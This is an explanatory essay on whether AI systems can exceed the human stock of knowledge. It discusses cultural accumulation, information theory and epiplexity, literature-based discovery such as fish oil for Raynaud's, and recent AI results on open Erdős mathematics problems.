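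The cultural account weakens the comparison, because culture changed as well as brains. People have probably had brains much like ours for well over 100,000 years, and for nearly all that time they were no closer to building a nuclear power station than chimpanzees were. Most of the difference in impact came later, as the cultural stock grew. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he says people also needed new ways of thinking that required no change in the brain.

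However, the long delay between the evolution of the human brain and the first power station is no reason to expect a similar delay with AI. Early humans had to build up a stock of knowledge before they could apply their abilities to physics. Under premise 3, an AI system has much of that stock from the start, so better reasoning could have large effects almost immediately. Premise 1 therefore tends to make forecasts later for a mind that has to build its own culture and earlier for one that inherits ours.

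The economist Robin Hanson expects a third pattern, in which AI moves the whole economy to a faster but steady rate of growth. He bases this on earlier transitions, roughly estimating that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry spread. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and nearly 70 times faster at the second. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson also argued that innovations spread between projects, so a single AI system would be unlikely to leave all the others behind. This argument fits the cultural account well because it treats progress as shared among many people. But two transitions are a very small sample, and a company can slow the spread of its innovations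 by keeping its methods secret.

### Learners that share what they know

People who expect AI to outpace humans can start from the same premises. If human progress depends on passing learning from one person to another, a learner that passes it on more accurately has an advantage. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains much of human thinking as a response to three limits: people have short lives, one brain each, and no way to copy its contents into another. Language, teaching and scientific journals help people cope with the third limit, but they transmit only a small part of what anyone knows.

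Machines can learn from much more text than a person can. A person has less than a million hours (114 years) to learn, while the language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text. Griffiths compares this with the output of someone talking without stopping for over 5,000 years. That figure counts every token as a word, but many tokens are only parts of words, so 3,800 years is probably closer. Even so, no person could read more than a small fraction of that text.

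Machines can also share experience. If a thousand copies of a program each practise a task for 40 hours in a simulator and send their results to one training process, then within a week or so every copy can benefit from 40,000 hours of practice, or about 20 years of full-time work. A human apprentice still has to practise for years, even under a master with 20 years of practice.

In Henrich's model of population size, exact copying makes the copying loss α zero, so average skill rises even with a single learner. No group would be too small to keep a skill, and programs could not lose one as the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks, provided someone kept the files. But if all the copies do exactly the same thing, the spread in their results, β, is also zero and skill stays the same, so improvement still depends on some of them trying something different.

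Combining what different copies have learned is also harder than copying one of them. Two copies that practise separately end up with different parameters, and averaging these can produce a model worse than either. Developers usually collect all the experience in one place and train a single model on it, which takes time and computing power. Sharing experience doesn't make it arrive sooner, so a thousand robots tending a thousand fields would still have to wait until harvest to learn how their crops turned out.

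Griffiths expects machines to differ from people in more than speed. The shortest solution to a scrambled Rubik's cube never takes more than 20 moves, but finding it requires an enormous table. Fast human solvers need around 50 moves because they use sequences they can memorise. Much of what culture passes on is presumably like those sequences, suited to people with small memories and short lives. A machine trained on it may therefore be able to use better methods than the ones in its training data.

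### Whether a language model can add to what it inherits

These forecasts all treat an AI system as a learner that can join a line of other learners. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up a great deal about supply and demand while leaving out most of the detail, so a buyer can act on it without knowing how the product was made. A large model likewise produces an incomplete but useful summary of the text and images in its training data, and can rearrange that material in new ways. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

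Farrell and colleagues contrast cultural technologies with intelligent agents. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence arrives and form new goals. Cultural technologies pass on and organise the results, but would be useless if nobody produced anything new. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models lack these agents' abilities and will not gain them by being made bigger. They also point out that the models depend heavily on people, including the tens of thousands of workers who rate their answers.

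If this account is right, premise 3 is true in only a limited sense. The model holds much of the stock of human knowledge, but only as a library does, and people still have to make the discoveries. AI could then change society a great deal without taking over discovery, and the paper compares its possible effects with those of print. It also suggests that large models could find connections across human knowledge that no individual has noticed. That would be progress beyond any one person's knowledge, although people might have to recognise which connections mattered.

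The position has changed little since. In an August 2025 follow-up, excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell acknowledges that the models have improved on various measures but keeps to the original view. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper from the same collaboration, calls it a category error to think that large models are becoming self-motivated agents.

One objection is that a thing can be both a cultural technology and a learner. Some medieval scribes wrote their own books as well as copying other people's. Calling a model a cultural technology describes where its knowledge comes from but doesn't establish what it can do with it. A person's mind also contains an incomplete summary of what others have said and written.

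The second objection is that the description fits some systems better than others. It is most accurate for a model that learns to predict text and then answers a single question. Developers now also train large models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and let them use tools, see the results and try again. A model that writes a program, runs it and corrects an error is using new experience to revise its work. Such a system can use a test suite to detect that its program has failed, whether or not Farrell and colleagues are right that large models have no conception of truth and falsity.

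They accept that artificial systems could in principle learn about the world as people do, and mention robotics as a field attempting this. In March 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from human ability. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers can turn a large model into such a system by adding tools and further training, or will need a different kind of machine. Researchers can settle that by testing whether a system improves on what it inherited, but not by calling it a "technology".

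### Generations of artificial agents

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, ran such a test with small reinforcement learning agents. They asked whether a series of agents that could watch their predecessors would do better than one agent that learned for as long as the whole series. The agents got no reward for copying and learned for themselves how much attention to pay to their predecessors.

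The agents faced three simulated tasks. In the first, they had to discover a hidden sequence of digits by guessing the next one, and gained or lost a point for each guess. In the second, they moved around a grid of 49 squares, seeing only the nine squares in front of them, and had to reach several goals in the right order. In the third, a version of the travelling salesperson problem, they had to find a short route through a set of cities without being able to see where all of them were.

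In one version of the experiment, each generation lasted a whole training run. Each new agent began with random parameters. At first it could almost always see an earlier agent, but the chance of seeing one fell steadily to zero, so by the end it had to perform alone. The table compares these agents with a single agent that trained without a break.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Digit sequence | After one generation of accumulation, agents beat a single agent that had trained for five generations' time |
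| Goals on a grid | Accumulating agents beat a single agent that had trained for as long as four rounds of accumulation |
| Route through 24 cities | After two generations, agents beat a single agent that had trained for five generations' time, but later generations improved less |

In the other version, a generation lasted only a few attempts. The agents' parameters stayed fixed, and only their memory of the current task changed. With four attempts, an agent's chance of seeing its predecessor at any moment fell from 100 per cent in the first attempt to 67 per cent in the second, 33 per cent in the third and zero in the last. Performance again improved over the generations, on sequences and maps the agents had not seen in training.

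For this second version, Cook and colleagues first trained the agents alongside an artificial expert that could see the whole task, and made the expert err some of the time. In the digit task, agents trained with a very accurate expert later accumulated less, apparently because they had learned to rely on others and explored too little. When the expert was too erratic, agents did not learn to copy at all. The best agents eventually did better than the flawed experts they had trained with. The result resembles that of the refinement tournament, in which the most successful strategies mixed copying with limited attempts at improvement.

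The results show that artificial learners can improve on what they inherit, at least in simple tasks, but the comparison with a single lifetime has some weaknesses. Each generation contained several agents, and in some tasks Cook and colleagues automatically chose the best one for the next generation to watch. They defined equal experience as the length of a lifetime multiplied by the number of generations, without counting how many agents were learning at once. In the short version of the route task, the agent meant to match the experience of all the generations learned little, so they could compare the generations only with an agent trained on shorter episodes.

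A simpler explanation for part of the advantage is that an agent that trains for a long time can settle too early on a mediocre strategy and stop improving. A new generation starts afresh, so it can avoid its predecessor's bad habits while still learning from its successes. To test this, the researchers gave a single agent a partial fresh start by resetting the last layers of its network. That helped in the digit task, but combining resetting with accumulation worked better than either alone, so inheritance seems to have contributed something that a fresh start did not. The result also complicates the idea that learners who never die must have an advantage, since replacing them helped here.

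Passing work from one model to the next does not always improve it. In 2024 Jérémy Perez and colleagues set up chains of language models in which each model received the previous model's text and produced a new version. Features such as tone and length drifted towards typical values, and they drifted more when the instructions gave the models more freedom. These chains had no reward or verifier to favour better versions, whereas Cook and colleagues' agents gained or lost points for their performance.

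Their agents also needed little time or computing power to gain experience. A simulator returned the result of each action immediately, so the experiments took half an hour or less on one to four graphics processors.

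## What counts as new information

The agents in those experiments learned from a simulator, which only ran its own program. Everything they discovered was in one sense already in the computer, but it was also new, because neither the agents nor the researchers had known the best routes in advance. Premise 4, that going beyond the human stock requires information the stock does not contain, is ambiguous in the same way. The stock could mean everything that follows from the records, or only what somebody has already worked out, in which case computation can add to it.

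### Shannon's measure

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined information by how much it reduces uncertainty. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, a roll of a fair eight-sided die carries 3, and a certain event carries none. The average over all possible outcomes is the entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is before seeing the outcome. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

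Let W be some part of the world, H the records that people have made of it, and M a model that someone computes from H alone. The data-processing inequality is then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;H)

A model built only from records cannot contain more information about the world than the records do. Processing the records can preserve or lose this information but cannot add to it, whatever the method or the speed of the computer.

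Suppose W is the result of three fair coin tosses, which makes 3 bits in all. A clerk writes down the first correctly, gets the second wrong one time in ten, and misses the third because he is at lunch. His note of the first toss carries 1 bit. His note of the second carries

1 − [0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9)] ≈ 0.53 bits

where the part in brackets is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The third toss contributes nothing, so I(W;H) is about 1.53 bits. A model that copies the notes exactly also has 1.53 bits. If it miscopies the second entry one time in ten, its version is wrong 18 per cent of the time, and its total falls to about 1.32. A second witness could raise the total, though. If another clerk recorded the second toss independently, with the same error rate, the two notes together would carry about 0.74 bits about it instead of 0.53.

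H covers all the records together, which may reveal things that no single record does. Suppose one notebook shows only whether two coins landed the same way up, and another shows only how the second coin landed. Neither notebook alone gives any information about the first coin, but together they show how it landed. The limit set by the inequality is therefore everything humanity has recorded, taken together.

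It applies only if everything in the model came through H. People's ratings of a model's answers, running programs, and searching the web can all bring in facts from outside the original records, so each has to count either as part of H or as new observation.

With that condition, the inequality proves that no computation on the records can reveal a fact about the world that they leave undetermined. A model may guess the third toss correctly, but half of such guesses will be wrong, and nothing in the clerk's notes helps to tell which. A model can still know things that nobody has observed. For example, past observations and the laws of motion determine when the eclipses of the next century will happen. The inequality does not show how much the existing records determine. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a few observations can reveal far more than people usually get from them.

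### What computation can add

The inequality does not limit what a system can learn to do. The rules of checkers fit on a page, and they determine whether either side can force a win. Someone who knows the rules therefore already has all the information needed, in Shannon's sense, because only one answer is consistent with them. Yet nobody knew the answer until 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play leads to a draw. Their project had begun in 1989, and the game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Nobody has solved chess, but the program AlphaZero, starting from only the rules, became stronger than any human player.

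Factoring is a similar case. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a moment with pencil and paper, but finding those factors from their product, 8,051, takes most people much longer. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number, the product of two primes, and challenged its readers to factor it. The number determined its factors, but a team didn't find them until 1994, with the help of about 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers. People could then read a secret message that the magazine had printed with the number almost 17 years earlier. They gained this ability without making any new observations of the world.

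Some researchers think such cases challenge the inequality, since decrypting a text makes it more useful even though decryption is only a computation. The blogger lydianottingham replies that this objection is irrelevant, which seems right, because mutual information does not measure how useful a text is to a reader who cannot break the code.

### The scandal of deduction

The same problem arises in logic. If the premises of a valid argument are true, the conclusion must be true as well, so it seems to add nothing to them. One common account measures the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. If every ship has sailed and the *Mary* is a ship, those premises already rule out the *Mary* still being in port, so the conclusion that she has sailed rules out nothing more. On this account no proof gives any new information, yet mathematicians spend years looking for proofs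 and learn something when they find them. In the 1970s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

Hintikka answered that some proofs do add information, because they bring in objects that the premises do not mention, as when a geometer draws an extra line to prove something about a triangle. His answer left out propositional logic, which deals only with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) argue that even this simple logic can be informative.

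Their argument starts from how hard it is to find out what follows from what. If a conclusion were simply contained in the premises, it should be easy to check whether it was there. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that, for logic that includes "all" and "some", no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows. For propositional logic, you can decide by trying every combination of true and false. However, 300 separate statements have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and most computer scientists doubt that any method is fast in every case.

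D'Agostino and Floridi attribute this difficulty mostly to "virtual information", meaning temporary assumptions that the premises do not supply. Suppose the match is off if it rains, and also off if it stays dry, because the pitch will be too hard. To conclude that the match is off, you assume first rain and then dry weather, although the premises don't establish either. Each assumption nested inside another can double the number of cases, so ten levels can produce 1,024. They describe a series of logics that allow more and more levels. Without any such assumptions, the time needed grows roughly with the square of the problem's length, and reasoning takes longer with each added level.

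On this view, a proof is informative because it takes work, and a harder proof can be more informative than an easy one. In *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, D'Agostino (2013) calls deduction informative but not empirical. He treats the ideal reasoner, who sees every consequence at once, as a limit that real reasoners can approach as their computing power grows.

### Information for a reasoner with limited time

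In mathematics, measuring information without considering computing time is misleading. kothasuhas's post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* points out that a short program could list every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts by trying all possible strings of symbols. Judged by the length of that program, mathematics contains hardly any structure, but the program would take far too long to reach an interesting theorem.

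Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes time into account. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes this total as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data once you have the program, and it shrinks as the program predicts better. For the best program, the first term is the data's "epiplexity" (short for epistemic complexity), which measures the regularities worth learning within the time limit. The second term is then the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

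For example, suppose a 500-bit program needs another 10,000 bits to specify the data, while a 2,000-bit program needs another 6,000. The totals are 10,500 and 8,000 bits, so the longer program is better, and the epiplexity is its length, 2,000 bits. If the longer program exceeds the time limit, the epiplexity of the same data is 500 bits.

A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than chance. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Because the seed determines the whole sequence, a million digits generated from a 256-bit seed have a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for secure generators, a reader with limited time finds the output almost as unpredictable as real coin tosses and has almost nothing to learn from it. Computation can therefore create information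 for such a reader, although here that information is useless noise.

Other computations create something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The rules are equally short, and under each one the first row determines the last, but the results differed greatly from rule to rule.

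| Rule | Networks' predictions | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly became very good | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide. A network without enough computing power to simulate every step can still learn how these shapes behave. In a further experiment, some networks could work through the steps one at a time. With enough computing power, these networks did much better, probably because they had found the short, exact method. Epiplexity then suddenly fell. More computing power usually lets a learner find more structure, but occasionally it lets the learner find a simple rule that produces all of that structure.

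The order of the data also matters, although it doesn't change Shannon's measure. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the moves before the final board, and others with the board first, so that they had to infer the moves that led to it. The second task was harder and had higher epiplexity. After some further training, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the networks trained on the harder task were better at judging which side was ahead.

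In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed a network only part of the table. The network learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program had never needed to do. The sequence carried information about the missing part of the table, so this does not violate the data-processing inequality. The result bears on whether a model can exceed the people it learned from, because it shows that a learner can acquire a skill that nobody used in producing its data.

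Epiplexity does not measure how much a learner knows about the world. A network trained on rule 54 has learned a lot of structure but nothing about the world outside the computer. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines a separate quantity for knowledge of the world, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment. The paper uses the name epiplexity for both quantities.

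The structure a learner finds may also be irrelevant to its intended task, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) compares two artificial data sets, one with elaborate background patterns but few clues relevant to the final test, and the other with simpler patterns and many clues. A score for total learned structure favoured the first in all three training runs, but the second produced better test results in two of them, by about 25 and 47 percentage points. However, Li's score mainly rewards low final prediction error, which Finzi and colleagues treat as a measure of unpredictability rather than structure, so the experiment supports the general warning more than it tests epiplexity.

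The theory is also incomplete. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data, but their estimates for real data grow much faster, and the quicker of their two estimation methods is not rigorous. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) objects that epiplexity describes the structure available in principle and leaves out how learning happens. These problems don't affect the simpler point that premise 4 needs, which is that what a reader can get from a record depends on how much time they have.

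### Four classes of knowledge

Questions fall into four classes according to how the existing records bear on them.

| Class | Relation to the records | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Someone has recorded the answer | The melting point of lead |
| Scattered | The answer follows easily from separate records, but nobody has put them together | Which captains were in port on a certain day, when one old register lists the ships and another their captains |
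| Derivable | The answer follows from the records, but only after much computation | Whether perfect play in chess ends in a draw |
| Unobserved | The records leave the answer undetermined | How many eggs are in a nest that nobody has looked into |

A fact is unobserved if two different answers would both fit everything on record, as three eggs and four eggs both would. If two people give different answers to a question about chess, one of the answers contradicts the rules, even if nobody can yet tell which. Scattered and derivable knowledge differ only in the effort needed, so the boundary between them shifts as computers get faster, but the boundary between derivable and unobserved knowledge moves only when someone observes something new. In practice, records often make an answer likely without settling it, as the clerk's unreliable note did for the second toss.

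The data-processing inequality proves premise 4 for unobserved facts. It doesn't support the premise for scattered and derivable knowledge, where a system can go beyond what anyone knows by using the records better. Premise 5, that the missing information comes only from new experience, is also secure only for unobserved facts. Someone could defend it more broadly by counting a formal proof checker's responses as new experience, which the argument's definition allows. But those responses arrive at computer speed, so needing them would hardly slow progress in mathematics.

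### Simulations and unanalysed data

If a simulation's equations and starting conditions are on record, its result can be derived from them. Running one still feels like doing an experiment, because the person running it often cannot predict the result. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which is about fundamental physics, describes simulation as a way to turn implicit structure into a form that a reasoner with limited computing power can use. How much a learner can still learn from a simulation depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model trained on simulated market crises. If the model has only the simulated prices, it has to learn the patterns from them, but if it also has the simulator's code, there may be little structure left to learn.

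Simulations of the real world are harder to classify, because their starting conditions are rarely exact. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation with the number 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. If forecast errors doubled every two days, meteorologists would need starting measurements 1,024 times as precise to forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, and no amount of computing can supply the missing digits. The exact weather on a day next year is therefore an unobserved fact even if the equations are perfect, though the typical weather for that season may be derivable. A simulation also shows only what follows from its equations, so if they are wrong or incomplete, someone has to compare the results with the world to find the errors.

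Unanalysed data can contain observations that nobody has noticed. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported a burst of radio waves, a few thousandths of a second long, that seemed to come from far outside our galaxy. The Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded it in 2001. The fact that the telescope had received such a signal was derivable before the team searched the archive, because the data already determined it. But the archived data were not enough to establish the signal's source. The same telescope had picked up similar-looking bursts, which astronomers traced in 2015 to microwave ovens at the observatory. For some years they could not be sure that the 2001 burst came from space, and they needed new observations of other bursts to make the case convincing.

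A large archive will also contain chance patterns. If researchers test 1,000 false hypotheses, each with a 1 per cent chance of fitting the data by luck, about ten will fit. To find out which patterns are real, they need data they did not use in the search. They can set aside part of the archive for this, but once they have used all of it, they need new observations.

Some regularities may be impossible to find in practice. *The program is still there* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that some sequences of N bits can be generated by a fast program of about √N bits, but that no reasonably fast search is likely to find even a program half as long as the sequence. For a million bits, a program of about 1,000 bits would exist, but such a search would probably not find one of 500,000. The regularity counts as derivable because the data determine it, but no reasoner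 with a realistic amount of time could expect to discover it from the data alone.

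## What can be got by combining and deducing from existing knowledge

How much a system could gain by combining scattered knowledge and deducing more from what is known depends on how much of the result is useful, and on whether anyone could recognise the useful part. The best-known example of combining records comes from medicine, and the clearest tests of deduction come from mathematics.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

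In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome after reading published papers. In this condition, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten until the skin turns white and numb. As *EpiphaNet* recounts, a few papers reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* notes that patients' platelets also tend to clump, and that fish oil reduces clumping.

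Some papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, and others linked those changes to Raynaud's disease, but none linked fish oil to Raynaud's. Swanson put these findings together and suggested that fish oil might help patients. He called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he looked for them where two groups of researchers were unaware of each other's work, and he later found a similar link between magnesium and migraine. The search for such links is now called literature-based discovery.

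The papers did not prove that fish oil would work. Thick blood might have been a result of Raynaud's and not a cause, in which case thinning it would have done nothing for the fingers. The hypothesis could be pieced together from scattered knowledge, but nobody had observed whether fish oil helps patients, and only a trial could settle that. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Among those whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cold no longer set off an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

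These numbers are small, and the trials of magnesium for migraine had conflicting results. In one German trial from 1996, the frequency of attacks fell by about 42 per cent with magnesium and 16 per cent with a placebo. Another German trial from the same year found no benefit. Swanson's reading produced two hypotheses worth testing, but it could not have shown which patients would benefit or by how much.

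### Inventions as combinations

Many inventions also combine things that already existed. Baltic shipbuilders, for example, hung a rudder on the kind of hinges used on castle doors. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from pairing old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses two varieties, and each successful idea can be used in later pairings. In the model, the number of possible pairs eventually grows so fast that the supply of ideas no longer limits economic growth, which then depends on how much effort people can put into developing them.

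Patents give some support to this picture. Hyejin Youn and colleagues (2015) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes the patent office assigns to the technologies in each invention. More than three quarters of the patents had at least two codes. Roughly 60 per cent introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this proportion stayed steady even as new codes became rare. But examiners choose the codes, and they may give two old ones to an invention based on a new principle. The study is therefore better evidence that combination is common than that all invention is combination.

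Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) looked at which journals each of 17.9 million papers cited together, and counted a pair as unusual if it occurred less often than expected by chance. Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs and a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited 5 per cent. Citations measure attention rather than truth, and well-known scientists may be freer to cite odd sources. Still, the pattern resembles the history of the kayak keel, in which one borrowed idea improved a design that hunters otherwise left alone.

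### More combinations than anyone can test

A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 1,000 ideas contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If 1,000 researchers each tested one combination a day, they would finish the pairs in about 500 days and the triples in about 455 years. Doubling the stock would multiply the pairs by about four and the triples by about eight, so the researchers would fall further behind as they learned more.

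People judge combinations before testing them, so much depends on how accurate those judgments are. Suppose that five of the 499,500 pairs are valuable, and that an expert recognises all five but also wrongly approves 1 per cent of the rest. The expert then approves about 5,000 pairs, only five of them valuable. Cutting the error rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the list to about 55. That improvement would save far more work than any increase in the supply of ideas.

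*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports an attempt to automate this kind of judgement. A program ranked possible connections to Raynaud's by how many intermediate links they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. A more elaborate measure ranked them lower, at 1,512th and 458th.

Someone working down the first list would have had to consider more than a thousand candidates before reaching fish oil. The same paper notes that Swanson did not make such an open-ended search in these cases. Checking a suspected connection between two things is much easier than finding the second one, and the papers he joined cannot explain why he suspected fish oil.

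### What AI has found in scattered records

Language models have read far more than any researcher, so they should be good at finding scattered knowledge. An early claim that they had done so turned out to be about a simpler task, finding solutions that already existed. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that its model GPT-5 had "solved" a problem by discovering that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The problem was one of more than a thousand left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

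Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted his post. Each answer was already on record rather than scattered across sources, but the people who wanted it had not been able to find it.

Finding existing results is still useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), to which Bubeck contributed, reports that the model searches for ideas, not just particular words, so it can find a result that another field describes in different terms. OpenAI had an interest in choosing good examples, but later experience with the Erdős problems is consistent with this claim. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind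 used Gemini to examine 700 problems listed as open. In January 2026 the team reported new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has deduced a result or recalled it. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted what he and a friend believed was the first solution a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. The model might have worked out the answer afresh or partly recalled it from its training data, and no one could tell which from the proof alone.

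Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a better test of whether a model can combine what it finds. In this system, several copies of a language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA came to be in so many species of bacteria. They had spent years answering this question in the laboratory but had not yet published their answer. These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells, but a shell needs a tail to get into a cell, and the researchers had found that the shells pick up tails from viruses that infect various species. Two days after they asked, the system's highest-ranked hypothesis was essentially the same.

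*New Scientist* then reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. At the time, the team thought this happened only inside a single infected cell. The remaining step was to realise that shells could also pick up tails outside the cell, including tails from viruses of other species. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had been published, but in different places, which makes the case a good modern equivalent of fish oil and Raynaud's. The system supplied the step that had taken the researchers longest to see, perhaps because it did not start from their assumption. But the researchers had chosen the question, and only their experiments showed that the top hypothesis was right. The system also proposed four other hypotheses. Penadés thought they all made sense, and his team began work on one that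 they had never considered.

One success on a question researchers had already answered doesn't show how often such hypotheses are good. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford studied that question with more than 100 researchers who work on language models. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated human and machine ideas without knowing which was which. The machine's ideas scored about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas about 4.8. But asking for more ideas soon produced mostly repeats. Of 4,000 ideas a model generated on one topic, only about 200 were distinct.

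In a follow-up the next year, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers rated the finished projects. Scores for the machine's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, and the machine's lead disappeared. Some of the apparent novelty may also have been borrowed. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 machine-written research documents, and the experts judged that 24 per cent closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. These studies used models from about 2024, and newer ones may do better. The studies still show that experts reading a proposal can mistake a weak idea for a good one, an error that matters most when ideas are easy to produce.

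### Mathematics as a test of deduction

In mathematics, a system can find out whether an idea works by computation alone. A proof needs no observation of the physical world, and the proof checker Lean can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. So if computation can take a system beyond what humanity knows, it should do so first in mathematics.

Open problems are a better test of premise 4 than problems that have already been solved, because no record contains their answers. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tests whether a model can find answers that the problem writers already have. Even a perfect score would add nothing to human knowledge.

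*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes such a test. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with no human help or internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

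With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled three more. The table lists all five.

| Problem | Question | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If no two groups of numbers from a set have the same sum, how small can its largest number be? | Smaller than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part of it nearly gets by with two? | No, if "nearly" is strict enough | 6 of 6 |
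| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | At least about √n, where the earlier bound grew like log n | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every branching pattern of a given size? | As few as Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Can the number of links a network may have while avoiding some pattern grow at any fractional power between 1 and 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

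The first problem dates from 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every group of numbers has a different sum, and the same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős conjectured that in any set of n positive integers with this property, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The ratio of the largest number to 2ⁿ is 8/16 for the first set and 7/16 for the second, and the best earlier construction for large sets had lowered it to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the ratio can be as close to zero as you like.

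These results went beyond civilisation level on five questions, some of which had occupied able mathematicians for decades. The ability is uneven, though, as 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed. The extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000. The test probably understates what the models can do, because a model may find a valid argument but reach its budget limit while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had translated.

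### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of claims in 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises these claims. The manuscripts cover 372 open problems, of which OpenAI counts 63 per cent as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most expensive service, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000.

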